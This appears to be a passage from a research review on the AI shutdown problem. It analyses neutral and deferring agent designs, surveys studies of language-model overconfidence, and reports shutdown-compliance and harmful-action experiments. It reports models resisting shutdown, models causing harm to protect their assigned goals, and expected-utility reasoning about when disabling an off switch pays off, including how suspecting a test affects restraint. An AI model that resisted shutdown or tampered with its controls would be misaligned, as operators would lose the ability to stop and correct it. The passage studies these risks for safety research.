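The neutral agent evaluates an option *given* each shutdown time, so the shutdown time can act as evidence. Suppose the agent will earn 2 by the end of its second step. A coin toss then decides whether a third step would earn nothing or 3. If the third step would earn nothing, the agent will reach it. If it would earn 3, operators will shut the agent down before that step with probability 0.8. The agent could build a robot in advance that cuts this probability to 0.2.

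| Option | Value given early shutdown | Value given late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build for free | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build at a cost of 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot makes late shutdown better news about the coin without changing how the coin lands, and a neutral agent with equal weights builds it if it is free. This is the "managing the news" problem that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Thornley notes that agents that follow causal decision theory have it too, because the evidence comes from the shutdown time, not from their own choice. The problem also makes neutral agents violate *independence*, the axiom that mixing the same third possibility into two options shouldn't change which is better.

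Thornley thinks the cost of such devices will usually deter the agent. In this example, the robot has to cost more than about 0.42 to deter it. He adds that the cheapest way to build such a device will probably be easy for people to notice, and that the agent won't give up anything to resist once the coin has landed.

Intervening on the shutdown time would remove the incentive. If we set the time to late from outside, the coin is still fair, so the agent earns 3.5 on average with or without the robot. But Thornley's derivation can't use that supposition, because a lottery specifies only the probability of each trajectory, not what causes what.

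The same weakness appears if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. In another of Thornley's examples, allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while resisting yields 0 and 10, because an agent that resists and survives expects to be able to make more. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would probably fail. This reply works if the switch is well guarded, but if the switch is easy to disable, the agent may succeed while hardly trying.

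### Recklessness and accidents

An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown may also do things that get it shut down. Suppose it can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn $100 more if it is still running at the next step. Working gives it a 99% chance of continuing, for an expected total of about $100, while stealing gives it a 1% chance, for an expected total of $3. But the neutral agent steals, because it compares the two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, and stealing earns $1 more in each case.

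Thornley answers that even if his proposed agent steals, it will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but retraining comes too late if the first theft does irreversible harm. Thorstad argues more generally that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance, and that the evidence for catastrophic resistance should be stronger before developers accept that loss.

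The agent can still be careful about some dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. Suppose a robot expects the signal at step 5 whether it crosses a road now or waits for a gap in the traffic. It will wait if waiting loses it 1 unit of value and crossing now has a 50% chance of losing it 4.

A neutral agent may also block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down. Any exact copies the agent makes of itself will also be neutral. He expects new agents that aren't neutral to be hard to make and easier for people to spot.

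### When interference becomes easy

Interference can become easier because it is more likely to work or because it costs less, and the two designs respond differently.

| Design | If success becomes more likely | If the attempt becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring agent that trusts people's vetoes | Still defers | Still defers |
| Deferring agent that trusts itself more | May interfere | May interfere |
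| Neutral agent, shutdown time reveals nothing | Still leaves the switch alone | Leaves it alone at any cost above 0 |
| Neutral agent, shutdown time is evidence | May interfere | May interfere |

The deferring agent does best on this test as long as it has something to learn from people, because it would leave its off switch alone even if disabling the switch took no effort or resources and was certain to work. But its restraint depends on beliefs that may change as it learns, and designers can't easily check those beliefs. The neutral agent doesn't need to respect anyone's judgement, so becoming more confident in its own judgement gives it no new reason to resist.

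Thornley's proof covers only situations in which resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off given some shutdown time and no better off given any other, so it doesn't cover resistance that uses no resources. He expects the condition to hold almost always, since resisting takes time and computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goal. But a software agent might be able to disable a switch with a single command, and training might not have taught it to avoid so small a loss.

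Designers can make tampering less attractive by training the agent to dislike it. Suppose that in the off-switch example this dislike is weak and subtracts only 1 more from the utility of an attempt. An agent that maximises expected utility then tampers only if q is above 0.8, instead of 0.7, so it still tampers with a switch that it can disable nine times out of ten. The same weak dislike would stop a neutral agent from tampering with that switch, even if tampering had no other downside.

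## How well current AI agents judge what they can carry out

An agent that tampers only when q, its chance of disabling the switch, is above 0.7 relies on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Suppose the real chance is 0.4, but the agent estimates 0.8. It values the attempt at 7 when it is worth 3, so it gives up work worth 6 to try, and its operators shut it down six times out of ten. Language-model agents make errors of about this size when they predict their success on programming tasks.

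An agent's estimates of its chance of success can be good in two ways. A *calibrated* agent succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. An agent that *discriminates* well gives higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail. An agent that solves 35% of its tasks and always predicts 35% is calibrated, but its estimates don't help it decide which tasks to decline. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

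### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, it gave its estimate before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it. In another, it gave its estimate afterwards, when it could also see the finished solution. In a third, it had to look for bugs in the solution before giving its estimate.

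| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates also did poorly at distinguishing successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. Seeing the solution didn't help, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, though 100 tasks are too few to establish that it made the estimates worse.

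Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally, and Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by rescaling the original estimates. Rescaling can correct an agent that is too optimistic on average, but it can't identify which of the agent's tasks will fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The experiment excluded hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short task before estimating whether it could.

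Models can be more overconfident on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the models lowered their predictions, but their actual success fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

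An agent that plans several steps ahead also has to predict its own behaviour, as Professor Procrastinate does. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reports that even the most capable models it tested had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request or whether a question would be difficult for them. When asked to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

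### Estimates while the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better as they work on a task. They ran ten models on 499 software problems and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering judged their chances no better than the others.

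Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a separate agent judged the unfinished work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58% when the work was a quarter done to 17% when it was three-quarters done, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks the model solved than on tasks it failed. The average must have matched the actual rate at some point, but even then the estimates would have been little help in deciding which tasks to abandon.

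The two experiments differ in who makes the estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the agents in its results were overconfident because an agent assessing its own work may tend to justify what it has already done. The paper concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs correction before anyone treats it as a probability. Pollock's measure and the formula for the value of an attempt both require a probability.

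### Learning to decline

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A model earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could decline any contract. If its chance of success is q, accepting is worth

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so a model that wants the highest average profit should accept when q is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average.

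The models could see their earlier results and were instructed to learn from failures. Some did, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, which accepted only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer and increased its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater general ability didn't guarantee better learning.

Even the models that improved remained overconfident. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little and became only slightly better, if at all, at telling which tasks it could do. It mainly became more cautious, accepting a contract only when its estimate was quite high. An agent with overconfident estimates can therefore make better choices by raising its threshold for accepting tasks. But a threshold that compensates for overconfidence on Python tasks may be wrong for other kinds of tasks.

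Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were consistent with their estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, they found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts, and it correctly classified nearly all of a model's choices. They conclude that the models were approximately rational given their estimates, and that bad estimates caused most of the bad decisions.

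This is good evidence that estimates and choices are correlated, but weaker evidence that the estimates determined the choices. The models gave both in the same reply, with the estimate first, so they may simply have kept their answers consistent. The researchers also fitted the thresholds to the choices afterwards. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a model is asked about the same case in several ways. It may be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that missing an event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins twice what it can lose. An agent that maximises expected utility would use a threshold of one third each time.

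### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state its confidence at every step of a task. The training reward includes a term

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the real chance of success is q, this term averages 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)². Only the last part depends on c, so the agent does best by stating its real chance.

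On recordings of three kinds of text-based tasks, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain came from simple cues, since a formula using only the number of steps and the output length matched or beat the trained agent on two of the three kinds. After Hathidara removed the influence of these cues, AUROC was still 0.63–0.81.

In a live version with household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail from its first step, but it had more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In the off-switch example, a similar agent might learn that a certain type of switch is hard to disable, but not whether a particular attempt is going wrong.

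Better estimates make an agent more useful, but not necessarily safer. The agent at the start of this section tries to disable a switch and will probably fail, and its operators then find out what it is willing to do. With an accurate estimate, it would leave the switch alone until its real chance of success rose above 0.7, so its attempts would be rarer but more likely to succeed. Barkan and colleagues similarly argue that poor self-assessment limits some of the risk from AI systems that might work against their overseers for now, but that self-assessment could improve rapidly.

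### Reliability on longer tasks

Instead of relying on its own judgement, an agent could estimate q from the success rates of similar agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how these rates change with task length, meaning the time a human expert takes to do the task, not the time the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against length.

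A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose its 50% horizon is 10 hours and its 80% horizon is 2 hours. If its chance of success follows a standard S-shaped curve against the logarithm of task length, it has a 95% chance on tasks of about 20 minutes and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 3 minutes. An agent that is right to expect success on short tasks can therefore be badly wrong to expect it on a long one. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

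An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it used q = 0.5 for every task in this range, it would be wrong about most of them. An agent that used one success rate for both faulty and sound locks would make the same mistake.

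METR also warns against applying the horizons too widely. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when their work is assessed as a whole.

The tests are also becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 50% horizons of around 110 minutes for leading models. METR (2026) later noted that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

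### When models are told to stop

An agent may leave its off switch alone because it is unwilling to interfere or because it expects to fail. Only an unwilling agent is likely to keep leaving it alone as q, the chance of success, rises. Shutdown experiments offer some evidence about which explanation applies to current models, but they also have to rule out confusion about what the model is supposed to do.

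Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the follow-up to Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems. The researchers mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down. If the model tried to hand in its answers first, they counted the run as non-compliant.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
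|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the model was unsure which instruction came first, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The last two rows support this conclusion, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted in those cases too.

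But the last row doesn't rule out that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task. An agent that maximises expected utility and cares only about finishing its task would also comply once the task was done, because it would have nothing to gain by resisting. A commenter on the study raises a related objection to the other results, that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's reason to avoid shutdown without removing that reason. The researchers reply that the model was just trying to finish its assigned task, and that the results can be explained without a more general motive.

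The wording matters for other models too. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time after Schlatter and colleagues made clear that shutdown should interrupt the task. This fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Models may also doubt that a request to stop is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a way to check. It inserted requests to stop into records of software work, producing 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in an average of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on three sets of tasks, respectively. The rate was highest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 11.7% on one set, and never above 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol or Fable 5.

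In an earlier version of the test, which gave models no way to check whether the request was genuine, Fable 5 failed to comply 23% of the time on a set where it always complied in the later version. Doubt about the request probably explains much of this difference, though the later version also reminded models that they could check. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on with the task, often saying they wanted to finish it, so doubt doesn't explain every failure to comply.

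A model in these tests could refuse to stop just by issuing its next command, which it had no obvious reason to think would fail. The high compliance therefore suggests that most of these models were willing to stop when asked, not that they expected refusal to fail. But as Biyani and colleagues point out, a model that prevented its operators from ever asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. The tests also cover only goals given in a model's instructions, not goals it may have acquired in training.

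### Never reaching the choice

A model may also leave a control alone because it never works out that it could interfere. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate this possibility from refusal:

P(harmful act) = P(the model reaches a decision) × P(harmful act | it reaches a decision)

One study tested a single older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 94 conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by causing harm. In a simulated mailbox, the model caused harm in 45% of runs when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to infer the harmful option, and to 3% when it also had to find the facts.

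The last figure is low partly because 84% of those runs ended with neither a harmful act nor a refusal. In the 16% that reached a decision, the model chose harm about one time in six (0.028 / 0.16). A model that was better at finding the relevant facts might therefore cause harm more often, even if it were no more willing to.

How a model has to answer also affects what it chooses. In a version that gave all the facts in one prompt, the model chose harm 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, but 74% when it had to issue a tool call. Asking this model what it would do would therefore underestimate how often it chose harm.

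### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these shutdown and harmful-action studies varies the stated chance, q, that interference will succeed, so none can show whether a model's restraint depends on it. An experiment could test this by giving a model a simulated task, telling it about a possible shutdown and a way to prevent it, and varying only the stated chance that prevention would work. With the payoffs from the off-switch example, the explanations predict different choices.

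| Stated q | Unwilling to interfere | Restrained only by expected failure | Weak dislike of interfering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Works | Works | Works |
| 0.75 | Works | Interferes | Works |
| 0.9 | Works | Interferes | Interferes |

The weak dislike subtracts 1 from the value of an attempt, as in the previous section, so it raises the threshold to 0.8. If we tested only low values of q, all three agents would look equally safe.

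The experiment should also vary the payoffs. If ordinary work carries a higher chance of shutdown, an agent restrained only by expected failure will act at a lower chance of success, while an unwilling agent will keep working. The chance of detection should be varied separately, because a model that expects to succeed might still hold back to avoid being caught.

A model might ignore the stated numbers, which would look the same as unwillingness. To check for this, researchers could give it a harmless choice with the same payoffs, such as between a safe contract and a risky one. If the model responds to q in that choice but not when the risky option is interference, expected failure is a less likely explanation for its restraint. Researchers should also make clear whether a shutdown takes priority over the task, and ask for the model's own estimate of q, since it may not believe the stated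 one.

It would be harder to stop the model from suspecting a test. Biyani and colleagues had other language models judge how likely each of their transcripts was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher, while those based on real developers' conversations averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a reference set of genuine transcripts. A prompt that offers a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown unnoticed would probably look much more artificial. If the model concludes that researchers are watching, it may leave the switch alone because it expects to be caught, whatever the prompt says.
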